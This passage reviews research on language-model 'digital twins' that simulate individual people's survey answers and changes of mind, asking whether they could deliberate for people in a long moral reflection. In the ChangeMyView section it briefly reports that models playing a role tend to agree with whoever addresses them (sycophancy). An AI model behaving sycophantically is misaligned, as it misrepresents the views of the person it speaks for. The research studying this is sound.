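Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, so they provided something about how participants differed from each other. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a similar result from the Psych-201 benchmark, where giving an ordinary chat model information about a person did not improve its predictions for that person.

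Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to what the model would say about anybody. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' did. On average, a twin's answers were 0.252 of the scale away from its participant's, but only 0.175 away from those of a model with no information about the participant.

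Twins were even closer, at 0.132, to simulations that knew only the person's demographics, which Peng and colleagues treat as evidence of stereotyping. They also found representation bias, with twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If the same bias holds for deliberators, a panel of simulated citizens would represent some people better than others even if it included everyone.

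The digital twins showed ideological bias. For instance, they were more willing than the people they simulated to let algorithms make hiring decisions and to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone.

The twins were also hyper-rational. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge that the participants lacked. People also tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the model's training data. A simulation may therefore reproduce a well-known human weakness because its training data described it, but fail to show the same weakness in a new situation.

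### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues report simulations that closely match their targets, while Peng and colleagues report digital twins that capture little about theirs. Some of this conflict disappears when the scores are compared on the same basis. Peng and colleagues' accuracy of 0.748 is a smaller improvement over chance than Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because random answers score 0.629 with partial credit but only 35% with exact matching. The 2024 version of Park's paper also reported high correlations, but Peng and colleagues note that these were calculated across questions, not across people.

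The Twin-2K-500 results show how much the choice of score can matter. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the original twins' accuracy as 89.0% of the participants' self-consistency. When they instead predicted each answer with the other participants' average answer, they got 92.6%. The average also beat the language model in three other datasets, including Peng's. The twins therefore scored well on accuracy because they tracked the average, but poorly on correlation because they could not tell people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that most models that filled in personality questionnaires after reading a person's writing stayed close to population averages.

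Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues measure how much of the individual variation around the average was stable and how much was noise that no simulation could predict. They found that 61.2% was stable. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The remaining 54.8 points came from how particular people responded to particular questions. For instance, someone may be more forgiving than most people about tax evasion but less forgiving about lying to a friend. The twins captured about a tenth of these question-specific differences, compared with 58% for a participant's own earlier answer to the same question.

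The twins captured roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific differences on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1% on the other 29 questions. Ahn and colleagues suggest that information about a person helps mainly when it relates to the question, although they could not tell whether the model lacked relevant information on the other 29 or failed to use it. The need for related information would also explain much of the difference between Park's results and Peng's. In Park's study, the interviews and the General Social Survey both covered politics, religion and family. Peng's participants had described their personalities and economic preferences and were then asked about algorithmic hiring and surcharges.

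Ahn and colleagues did not reanalyse Park's simulations, which were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answer. In their revision, Park and colleagues also reran several of Peng's tests. Their demographic simulations failed in the way Peng describes, agreeing with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Both kinds ran on the same model, so the added information must have made the difference. The richer simulations also leaned slightly more towards the individual than towards the demographic stereotype, and their accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. Park's and Peng's teams agree that simulations are too rational in economic games, where richer information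 did not help.

Peng and colleagues also object that the data from the 2024 research are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the interviews overlap with the test questions. Park and colleagues screened out overlapping questions and report how many answers the transcripts still reveal, which partly answers the objection. An independent team would still need the transcripts to check the screening.

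The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. It raised accuracy in Park's study, where the training data included other people's answers to the test questions. In the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with the original, fine-tuning made the model worse at capturing question-specific differences. One of these models was tested on questions from Peng's new studies, which might explain its result, but the other did worse even on other participants in the survey it was trained on. In Peng's studies, fine-tuning also raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it made the twins less like the particular people they were supposed to imitate.

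In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested simulations on a long-running panel of Dutch households. For samples of 500 respondents, they used answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questions about subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, a model with no personal information matched 47.8% of answers. The best simulation gave Gemini 3 Flash a profile of the person and related earlier answers, and matched 53.6%. The same model matched 51.5% from background facts alone, so a person's survey history added only about two percentage points. In Park's study, going from demographics to interviews and surveys added more than 12 points.

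The Dutch simulations were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents whose answers followed a common pattern. They were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. If simulations shift unusual opinions towards common ones, they could lose dissenting views like opposition to slavery in Aristotle's Athens, which are the views most important to examine in a long reflection.

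### Whether acquaintances and experts can tell the difference

Survey scores do not show whether a simulation would convince people who know the person it imitates. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build simulations with five different methods. The volunteer and the simulations answered the same 60 questions, half small talk and half about personal opinions and preferences. Judges then ranked the replies by how likely they seemed to be the volunteer's. Seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any simulated one. Five strangers who had read only a short profile did not, and they ranked one simulation's replies significantly higher than the volunteer's.

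Fine-tuning on the messages mainly helped the simulation match the volunteer's style, while looking up relevant old messages helped it match their opinions. When asked about living in a big or a small city, the volunteer preferred big cities because of the people one meets there. A simulation that relied on fine-tuning alone sounded casual but took no position, replying that both had their appeal and asking for the other person's view. The experiment involved one volunteer and 12 judges, and it used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might well do better. Even then, the contrast between friends and strangers would be a reason for caution about judging a simulation by how human it seems.

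In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with live conversation. They simulated 12 people and had 114 participants who knew them exchange messages for three minutes with either the real person or a simulation. The best simulation was a small open model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a memory system. Participants took it for the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best model that relied on prompting. When they were talking to the real person, they recognised this in 71% of conversations.

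Removing the memory system lowered the best simulation's pass rate only to 42%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The simulation seems to have passed mostly because it wrote like the person, with little help from what it knew about the person's life. A simulation that deliberates on someone's behalf needs to hold that person's opinions, but it doesn't need to share their writing style.

In an early test of this kind, Schwitzgebel and colleagues examined philosophical opinions directly, using a GPT-3 model of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked readers to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer 51% of the time, and readers with no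 background in philosophy did little better than chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that the experts' advantage was smaller than expected.

The experts judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett, and four answers could all sound like him while taking different positions. To show that the model reproduced his views, the researchers would have had to compare what the answers claimed. The experiment does show that even people who have studied a philosopher closely can be poor judges of whether a simulation represents his views accurately.

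### Opinions that fit together too well

A later study, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), compares philosophical positions directly. It used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about scientific realism from 0 to 100. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, including things nobody can perceive directly, such as electrons. Its main rival in the survey was instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for making predictions. GPT-3.5 then answered as each of the 535 participants. The prompts described each physicist only by field, type of research and years of experience, but gave each philosopher's stated position in the debate.

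The simulated groups' average ratings differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model correctly simulated physicists as somewhat more realist than philosophers, but the simulated opinions varied too little within each group. Real physicists' ratings often spread across the whole scale or concentrated at one end, while the simulated ratings clustered around a typical value. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that a simulation's resemblance to the individual it represents can be limited.

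The simulations were also more coherent than their targets. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera scored how consistently each participant favoured realist statements over instrumentalist ones, or the reverse, from 0 for random ratings to 50 for complete consistency. Simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real ones, and simulated philosophers 5.0 points higher. GPT-3.5 is an old model and its prompts contained very little, so better simulations might give more varied answers, with averages closer to those of real people. But newer research has also found excess coherence. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Shi and Haupt (2026) found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlate too strongly and that further training only partly fixes this.

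Park and colleagues found the same pattern in the general public when they measured eight distortions known from earlier research on simulated samples.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between simulated and real distributions of answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
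| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the earnings-maximizing choice in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

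Interviews and surveys closed 46% to 64% of the gap on seven of the eight measures and made no difference on the other. None of the distortions disappeared. Even with a two-hour interview and a survey in the prompt, the average correlation between pairs of answers was almost twice as strong as in real people. The fine-tuned model reduced this excess further, again using other people's answers to the same questions.

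These distortions concern the whole sample, but they suggest how simulations of individuals go wrong. Someone's views on abortion predict their views on gun control fairly well, so a model that lacks specific information will tend to fill in the expected answer, even though many people hold the unexpected one. Park and colleagues note that high accuracy on individual answers does not rule this out, because a simulation can get most of a person's answers right and still exaggerate how closely their opinions fit together.

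Even a few missing inconsistencies may matter to a simulation's reflection, because moral reflection often starts from a conflict between two of a person's beliefs. Someone may believe that everyone's life counts equally and also that they should save their own child before five strangers. The conflict gives them a reason to think further, and they might give up the principle, make an exception to it or learn to live with both beliefs. A simulation that infers the person's view about their child from their belief in equality may say that the five strangers come first. It would then begin reflecting without the conflict that the person still has to work through.

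## Predicting how a person changes their mind when given new arguments

Premise 3 requires that new arguments change a simulation's opinions in the same way they would change the target's. A long reflection would consist largely of such changes, so failing to predict them would matter more than getting a few survey answers wrong.

### Why identical opinions can change differently

Suppose Anna and Ben give the same answers to a questionnaire about assisted dying. Both strongly oppose legalizing it, both are sure that relatives would put pressure on patients, and both are sure that helping someone die is wrong. But Anna opposes legalization mainly because of the pressure, and Ben mainly because of the principle. A very simple model of each of them would be

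opposition = a × P + b × W

where P is how sure the person is about the pressure, W is how sure they are that helping someone die is wrong, and a and b are the weights they give to these beliefs. Let P and W be 1 for both people. If Anna's weights are 0.8 and 0.1, and Ben's are 0.1 and 0.8, each has an opposition of 0.9.

They then read a study that finds little sign of pressure in a country where assisted dying is legal. Both accept the finding, so P falls to 0.2. Anna's opposition drops to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.26, while Ben's drops only to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8, or 0.82. The questionnaire recorded what they believed but not how much each belief mattered to their conclusion. A simulation based only on the questionnaire would have no grounds for treating them differently, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

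To predict a change of mind, a simulation has to predict whether the person's opinion changes, in which direction, how far, and why. The reason matters because it affects later changes. If Anna gives up her opposition because of the study, she will probably return to it if the study turns out to be faulty, but a correction to the study should make little difference if she changed her mind after hearing how a friend's father died.

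The scores that researchers use for predictions of a person's current answers can mislead when the task is to predict changes of mind. If nine people in ten keep their opinion after reading an argument, a simulation that never changes its mind will get 90% of the final opinions right. A useful test therefore has to score how well the simulation predicts the changes. It also can't use the person's self-consistency as a benchmark, because researchers can't measure someone's first reaction to the same argument twice.

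### Replies that changed people's minds on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta symbol. The deltas record which arguments persuaded which people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses this record to compare eight language models with the posters.

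They selected 2,262 posts in which at least one direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which produced 3,016 pairs. They gave each model the post and one reply at a time, told it that it had written the post, and asked whether the reply had changed its mind, either completely or enough to require substantially changing the original claim.

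Chen and colleagues measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the model and the poster agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because half of the replies had succeeded, a model that guessed would be right half the time however often it said yes, so pₑ is 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, which matched the posters about 54% of the time, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which matched them about 59% of the time.

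The models made similar numbers of mistakes, but of different kinds. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7 and one of two Qwen models were resistant, meaning they more often rejected an argument that had persuaded the poster than accepted one that had failed. GPT-5.5 and three others were receptive, making the second mistake more often. MiniMax-M2.5 made both mistakes equally often, though its verdicts varied a good deal when Chen and colleagues repeated the test. The percentages in the table are calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

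| Model and instruction | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | Verdicts that matched the poster's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 62% | 27% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, playing the poster | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 16% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, observing the poster | 76% | 17% | 53% |

The last row comes from a second version of the test, in which the prompt told each model to act as an outside observer and predict whether the reply would change the poster's mind. All eight models became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict under both instructions only 41% of the time, but was about equally accurate under each. Chen and colleagues think role-play makes a model more receptive because the challenger then addresses it directly, and language models tend to agree with whoever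 is talking to them (sycophancy). Rewording one instruction could therefore make a simulated deliberator stubborn or gullible without making it any more like the person it simulates.

The models also differed from people in which features of an argument persuaded them. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both. Replies that shared few words with the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people and made no difference to models, while words such as "we" and "our" made replies less persuasive to models and had no clear effect on people. Premise 3 requires the simulation to respond as its target would, even though ignoring a confident tone may be good reasoning.

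The finding about shared words is the most troubling of these for a long reflection, which is meant to find considerations that people have not thought of yet. Chen and colleagues measured overlap in vocabulary, so a reply that put an old idea in new words could count as novel. Models may still undervalue new ideas, because a consideration from outside the post may connect with something else the poster believes, and the model knows nothing about the poster's other beliefs.

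A language model also sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility (which includes personal experience and expert authority). Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models on average. There were only about 60 of these replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replies that combined all three appeals were much more common and persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

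They found no such difference between subjects. About 45% of the posts made a claim about values, and the rest were split almost evenly between facts and policies. Models agreed with posters about equally poorly on all three.

Different models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, while GPT-5.5's kappa with the posters was 0.178. This weakens the safeguard of simulating the same person on several companies' models and trusting the result if they agree, because the models could share a way of judging arguments that the person does not.

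These results are weaker evidence about simulations of individuals than they may seem. The models had no information about a poster beyond a single post, and Chen and colleagues describe this as a baseline, not a faithful simulation of anyone. The record of who changed their mind is also imperfect. A poster may never have read a reply recorded as unsuccessful, or may have been persuaded by it later in the discussion, so even a perfect copy of the poster might score well below 1. But such errors alone would not explain why new vocabulary helps a reply with people and hurts it with models.

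### Arguing against one's own view

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested worked from far more information, namely hundreds of their targets' earlier answers. In one of the 19 studies, 1,001 people rated their support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, from 0 to 100. They then considered the other side, wrote one argument for that side that they found compelling, and rated their support again. Their twins did the same.

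The twins changed their attitudes less than half as much as people did. People moved 6.17 points towards the other side on average and twins moved 2.80, and both shifts were statistically significant. The researchers had wanted to know whether twins would abandon their attitudes too easily, since developers train language models to be obedient.

The twins differed from people more in the spread of their changes than in the average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the changes varied, was 14.80 points for people and 2.43 for twins. Arguing the other side affected some people far more than others, while nearly all the twins made a similar small adjustment. Doubling every twin's change would bring the average close to the human one, but would raise the standard deviation to only 4.86.

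People and twins also differed in who changed most. People with more extreme attitudes changed less, while twins with more extreme attitudes changed more, tending to move back towards the middle of the scale. The expected change was about 2 points smaller at either end of the scale than in the middle for people, and about 3 points larger for twins. Peng and colleagues suggest that people with extreme attitudes tend to be more certain of them, and that twins may not reflect this certainty.

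The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and the differences are small. The scoring may also account for some of the human pattern. People who began exactly in the middle had no opposing side to move towards, so the researchers counted their movement in either direction as a positive change, which raises the average for neutral people.

The written arguments offer some evidence about whether twins reproduce people's reasons. Peng and colleagues used a language model to score how similar each person's argument was to their own twin's and to a randomly chosen twin's. The average similarity was 0.19 with their own twin and 0.18 with a random one. The difference was statistically reliable, but a person's own twin did hardly better than a stranger's twin at finding the argument that the person would find compelling.

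The experiment does not fully separate how a twin responds to an argument from how it chooses one. Each person and each twin wrote their own argument, so a twin may have changed its view less because its argument was weaker. The instructions also differed, for technical reasons. People were asked to think of reasons why a basic income might be a good or bad idea, depending on their first answer, while twins were told only to take a different position from their own. A cleaner test would give people and twins the same argument.

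Twins were sometimes more responsive than people. In another of the 19 studies, participants wrote about a time when they felt grateful or lacked control, and this changed the twins' reported feelings more than the people's. In a third study, researchers reminded participants to think about accuracy before sharing entertainment headlines. The reminder made twins better at favouring true headlines over false ones, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on people. As with the default effect, the twins may have reproduced published findings instead of their targets' behaviour.

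### Seeing what other people think

People also change their minds when they learn what others believe. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated an earlier experiment on this effect with digital twins of 341 of its participants. In the original experiment, each participant rated a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw other participants' ratings and reasons, could revise their own, and chose whose opinions to see in later rounds. Everyone completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases.

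The researchers ran every case on 12 openly available models. Each twin saw the same opinions its target saw, but its prompt described the target only by demographics and five broad personality traits. The twins had no memory of earlier rounds, so the study can show how a twin responds to one set of opinions but not how its changes build up over time.

The twins changed their ratings more than people did, and how much a person changed correlated only weakly with how much their twin changed. Proma and colleagues also measured conformity, by correlating the size of each change with the gap between the participant's own opinion and the average opinion they were shown. A high correlation means that participants reliably move towards the opinions of those around them. The correlation was about 0.32 for the human participants and higher for 11 of the 12 models, and the difference was statistically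 significant for eight of these. The highest correlation for any model was 0.55, and the only model below the human figure, a small one, scored about zero.

Many twins also gave inaccurate first ratings. Models that work through a problem before answering gave the statements an average first rating of 1.45, compared with about 2.25 for the participants. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have recognized errors that people missed. A twin that starts much further from the opinions around it has more room to move, so its inaccurate first rating could explain part of its larger change. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each twin its target's actual first rating and asking it to predict only the revision.

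The twins did better at choosing whom to follow. The average opinion of the people a twin chose correlated strongly with the average opinion of the people its target chose. But participants preferred people who agreed with them, and twins run on seven of the nine models that could complete this part showed a weaker preference. On average, they chose people whose opinions were further from their own than participants did. Over several rounds, this could expose a twin to arguments that its target would have avoided.

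### Too stubborn or too compliant

Twins changed their views too little when Peng and colleagues asked them to argue with themselves, and too much when Proma and colleagues showed them other people's opinions. These may be different weaknesses. Writing an argument involves no social pressure, but seeing a list of other people's ratings involves a lot, and a sycophantic model would yield to it. Peng's twins also had hundreds of previous answers to keep their views stable, while Proma's had a short description.

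The prompts may have contributed as well. Peng's team told each twin to "remain consistent with the persona's previous answers". Proma's team asked for a short rationale "explaining your update", which implies that the rating will change. Neither team tested the effect of this wording, but the ChangeMyView results show that changing the instructions can make a receptive model resistant.

A builder could probably tune a simulation to change its mind as often as people do. It is harder to make it change its mind when the person it simulates would. Suppose an argument persuades 30 out of 100 people, and the simulations of those 100 people are tuned so that 30 of them change their minds. If which simulations change is unrelated to which people do, on average only 9 of those 30 simulations will match a person who was persuaded.

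### Whether past reactions predict new ones

All of these simulations lacked information about how their targets had responded to earlier arguments. A person's past reactions might reveal things that their opinions do not, such as whether statistics or personal stories usually sway them. The best support for this idea comes from research on advice for people who want to quit smoking.

In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict how individual smokers would rate messages about coping with cravings. The 301 smokers, aged 18 to 30, had each read ten messages from a set of 124. Some messages suggested ways to distract oneself from a craving, and others recommended accepting it without judgement. The smokers rated each message on five-point scales for its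 content, how much it would help them cope with a craving, and how much it would help them quit. Han and colleagues gave the models a profile of each person and the person's ratings of seven messages, then asked them to predict the ratings of the other three.

The best digital twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for coping and 49% for quitting. Language models without the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39%, and conventional statistical models that used only facts about the person reached at most 38%. When the researchers merged the five options into positive, neutral and negative, the twins were right 66% to 75% of the time. Their predictions were also spread more widely over the scale, like the real ratings, instead of clustering on one or two options.

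Just seven past reactions clearly improved the predictions, which fits Ahn and colleagues' suggestion that information about a person helps mainly when it relates to the question.

It is less clear whether the twins learned which messages suited each person. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, and seven ratings are enough to show this, so a twin could do well just by predicting high ratings for them. Comparing the twins with a simple forecast based on each person's own average rating would help to show whether they had learned more than this, but the statistical models that Han and colleagues used for comparison had no access to earlier ratings.

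The smokers judged how helpful a message would be, which is different from changing their minds. Someone can find a message helpful and go on smoking. Han and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings are associated with later changes in belief and behaviour, but accept that ratings may not fully capture a message's actual effect. Everyone in the study also already wanted to quit or was trying to. The messages offered them ways to reach a goal they had, whereas arguments in a long reflection would often ask people to reconsider their goals.

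### Debates and deliberative polls

In a long reflection, deliberators would presumably argue with one another as well as read arguments alone. Researchers could test how well simulations predict the effects of both by using deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups and answers the questionnaire again. They could build a simulation of each participant from the first set of answers, put the simulations through the same process, and compare the simulations' final answers with the participants'.

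The comparison would have to follow individuals. Suppose that in a poll of 100 people, 20 move from opposing a policy to supporting it and 10 move the other way, so support rises by 10 percentage points. A simulated poll in which ten other people become supporters, and nobody else moves, would show the same rise. But it would be wrong about 40 people: the 30 who changed their minds and the 10 it wrongly predicted would.

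If the simulations are meant to represent the public as a whole, it is reasonable to judge a single poll only by its overall result. In a longer process, it also matters who holds which view and why, because the next discussion depends on this. If an economic argument persuaded the simulated supporters but an appeal to fairness persuaded the real ones, a new economic forecast could reverse the simulated result without changing the real one.

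Simulations of group discussion give some reason to expect errors even in the overall result. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a bias towards accurate answers drove simulated groups to consensus, and other work in which the models' own social biases overrode the political positions they had been assigned in a debate. These biases and the conformity that Proma and colleagues measured are a particular danger for the long reflection. Simulated people might converge because they share a model and give way to one another too easily, and an observer could mistake this for the convergence that MacAskill hopes for.

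### Modelling beliefs explicitly or training on changes

A defender of premise 3 can point out that nobody designed these simulations to reproduce how people change their minds. Most were general-purpose models with a description of the person in the prompt. Two kinds of improvement might close the gap between the simulations and real people.

One approach is to give the simulation an explicit structure of beliefs. The equation for Anna and Ben is a tiny example. A fuller version would be a network in which each belief is linked to the beliefs that support it, with a weight on every link. A builder could draw up the network by asking people in interviews why they hold each opinion and what would make them give it up. When a new argument weakened one belief, the program would calculate the effect on the others, and the language model would put the result into words. Each change would then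 come with a reason that the target could check.

The approach handles the problem of Anna and Ben well, because an interviewer could ask them whether they would still object if patients were under no pressure. But people are not always right about what would change their minds. Ben might say that he would never accept assisted dying, then change his view when his sister became ill. A new argument can also introduce a consideration that the network does not contain. The language model would then have to guess a weight for it, which brings back the original difficulty of predicting how this person would respond to something new.

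None of the experiments by Chen, Peng or Proma and their colleagues used an explicit network of this kind, so they do not show that it would fail. Peng and colleagues' results give some indirect support for collecting new kinds of information. They trained a conventional statistical model to predict answers in their studies, using each participant's 500 earlier answers and up to 650 other people's answers to the same question. Its predictions still had a correlation of less than 0.29 with the real answers. If the earlier answers contain little of the relevant information, a more capable language model cannot extract much more from them, but questions about people's reasons might supply it.

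The other improvement is to fine-tune a model on observed changes of mind. ChangeMyView already has thousands of examples. Training on them might correct the models' general bias toward familiar vocabulary and credentials, but the model would mainly learn how the forum's users respond on average. Peng and colleagues tried a related approach by basing twins on Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human behaviour in psychological experiments. These twins did worse than twins based on GPT-4.1. This might be because Centaur is built on an older model or because of the format of the questions, so the result does not rule out fine-tuning.

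To learn how a particular person changes their mind, a model would need examples of that person doing so. A builder could show the person a few hundred arguments on different subjects, record their opinion and reasons before and after each one, and hold back some of the records for testing. Han's results suggest that even a few reactions could help. But each argument that persuaded the person would change their views, so the model would be learning from someone who was changing while the data was collected.

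To simulate a person who has died, the builder would have to rely on their letters, diaries and messages. These sometimes describe a change of mind, but people rarely write down the arguments that left them unmoved. Such an archive would contain many more successful arguments than failed ones, so a model trained on it could accept more arguments than the person would have.

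## Whether accuracy on surveys carries over to long reflection

Premise 4 requires a simulation to keep matching the person it simulates through far more thinking than anyone can check. In most tests, a simulation gives a single answer, and even Proma and colleagues' experiment on belief change lasted only three rounds.

In long reflection, later steps depend on earlier ones. Someone who decides early that animals matter as much as people will apply that decision in all their later conclusions about farming, wild nature and space settlement. A simulation of that person that decides otherwise will soon be working on different questions. Errors matter less in a survey, because a wrong answer to question 12 does not change question 13.

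Reflection also leads to questions that nobody has asked yet. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Kim and Lee fine-tuned a language model on the General Social Survey and found that it predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Those were still survey questions in familiar words, whereas a long reflection may need concepts that do not exist yet.

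People learn as they reflect, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words, such as a feel for which kinds of argument tend to go wrong. A simulation whose weights stay fixed can keep what it learns only as text, so it loses whatever it does not write down. Nobody can check its final conclusions against those of the person being simulated, because that person has not done the reflection.

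### How errors accumulate

Suppose a reflection has 20 steps, each building on the last, and the simulation has a 90% chance of drawing the same conclusion as its target at each step. If it never recovers after diverging, it has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of reaching the target's final conclusion. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Match at each step | Same path after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
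|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The person being simulated might not follow the same path twice. If they could start again with no memory of the first attempt, and repeated each step 95% of the time, they would retrace a 20-step path only 36% of the time. That 36% would be a fair benchmark for the simulation, just as self-consistency is the benchmark for survey answers. Nobody can measure this rate for a living person, because it would require returning them to their starting state.

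The calculation changes if the simulation can recover. Let e be the chance that a simulation that agrees with its target stops agreeing at the next step, and r the chance that one that disagrees comes back. If a is the probability that they agree now, the probability at the next step is

a′ = (1 − e)a + r(1 − a)

and in the long run it settles at r / (e + r). With e = 0.1 and r = 0.4, that is 80%, and it stays there however long the reflection lasts. With the same error rate and r = 0.01, it is only 9%. The rate of recovery therefore matters as much as the rate of error, although survey research measures only something like the second.

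Agreement here means the simulation and the target hold the same conclusion at the same time, even if they reached it in different ways. The 80% figure is for a single conclusion, so if the reflection had to settle ten unrelated questions, the simulation would agree with the target on all ten only 11% of the time.

Some errors in simulations are random. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. On one of the study's two language models, simulations built with existing methods switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, with no new argument to prompt the change. A new method reduced this to 7.4%. Builders can also reduce random error by running a simulation many times and averaging the results.

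Averaging does not reduce an error that is always in the same direction. If each step moves an opinion by one unit in a random direction, after n steps the opinion is typically about √n units from where it started. A constant bias of 0.1 units per step moves it 0.1n units. After 100 steps the two distances are equal, at 10 units. After 10,000 steps, random error has moved the opinion about 100 units and the bias has moved it 1,000. A short test could easily miss a bias that would decide the outcome of a long reflection.

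### Whether reflection converges

The rate at which a simulation recovers from mistakes depends largely on the subject. Two people who make different mistakes adding up the same column of figures will agree once they check their work, because the figures have one sum. If moral reflection works like this, a simulation that makes a mistake should eventually encounter an argument that corrects it, and the convergence MacAskill hopes for among people would also be a reason to trust simulations of them.

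The outcome of moral reflection may instead depend on the path taken. Suppose someone believes that preventing suffering comes first and also that adults may choose how to live. If they first study a case in which a free choice led to terrible suffering, they may limit their belief about choice and interpret later cases in that light. They may instead limit their belief about preventing suffering if they start with a case in which officials ruined lives by trying to prevent it. Each order leaves them with a settled view that makes the other view look mistaken. Nothing would then correct a simulation that went wrong early, and r would be close to zero.

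Nobody knows which description fits people, since nobody has carried out a long reflection. The AI researcher Wei Dai raised this difficulty in an exchange with Christiano. Dai sees two ways to become confident in a machine that deliberates. The first is to understand good reasoning well enough to verify that the machine does it. This doesn't work for an imitation learned from data, because nobody can read its reasoning methods off the model's weights. The second is to show that the machine reaches about the same range of conclusions as a group of people would in a safe and supportive setting. That requires data on what such people eventually conclude, which do not exist for philosophical questions. Even if the machine matched people well on known cases, it could differ greatly from them on unusual ones.

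One possible answer is that the people would first agree on rules for their deliberation, and a machine would then only have to follow them. Dai objects that they would probably spend a long time exploring different ways to deliberate, and that any rules they adopted would include ways to change those rules. Knowing where the reflection leads would require predicting with high confidence which procedures the group finally settles on. The group might also never settle on any, or its choice might depend on the question and on who took part.

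Long reflection is demanding to simulate because it depends on how a person decides whether to trust intuitions about unusual cases, whether to defer to experts, and when to stop and accept a conclusion. Survey questions rarely cover these procedures. A simulation could therefore match its target on every moral question in a test and still differ in how long it considers an awkward question before settling on an answer.

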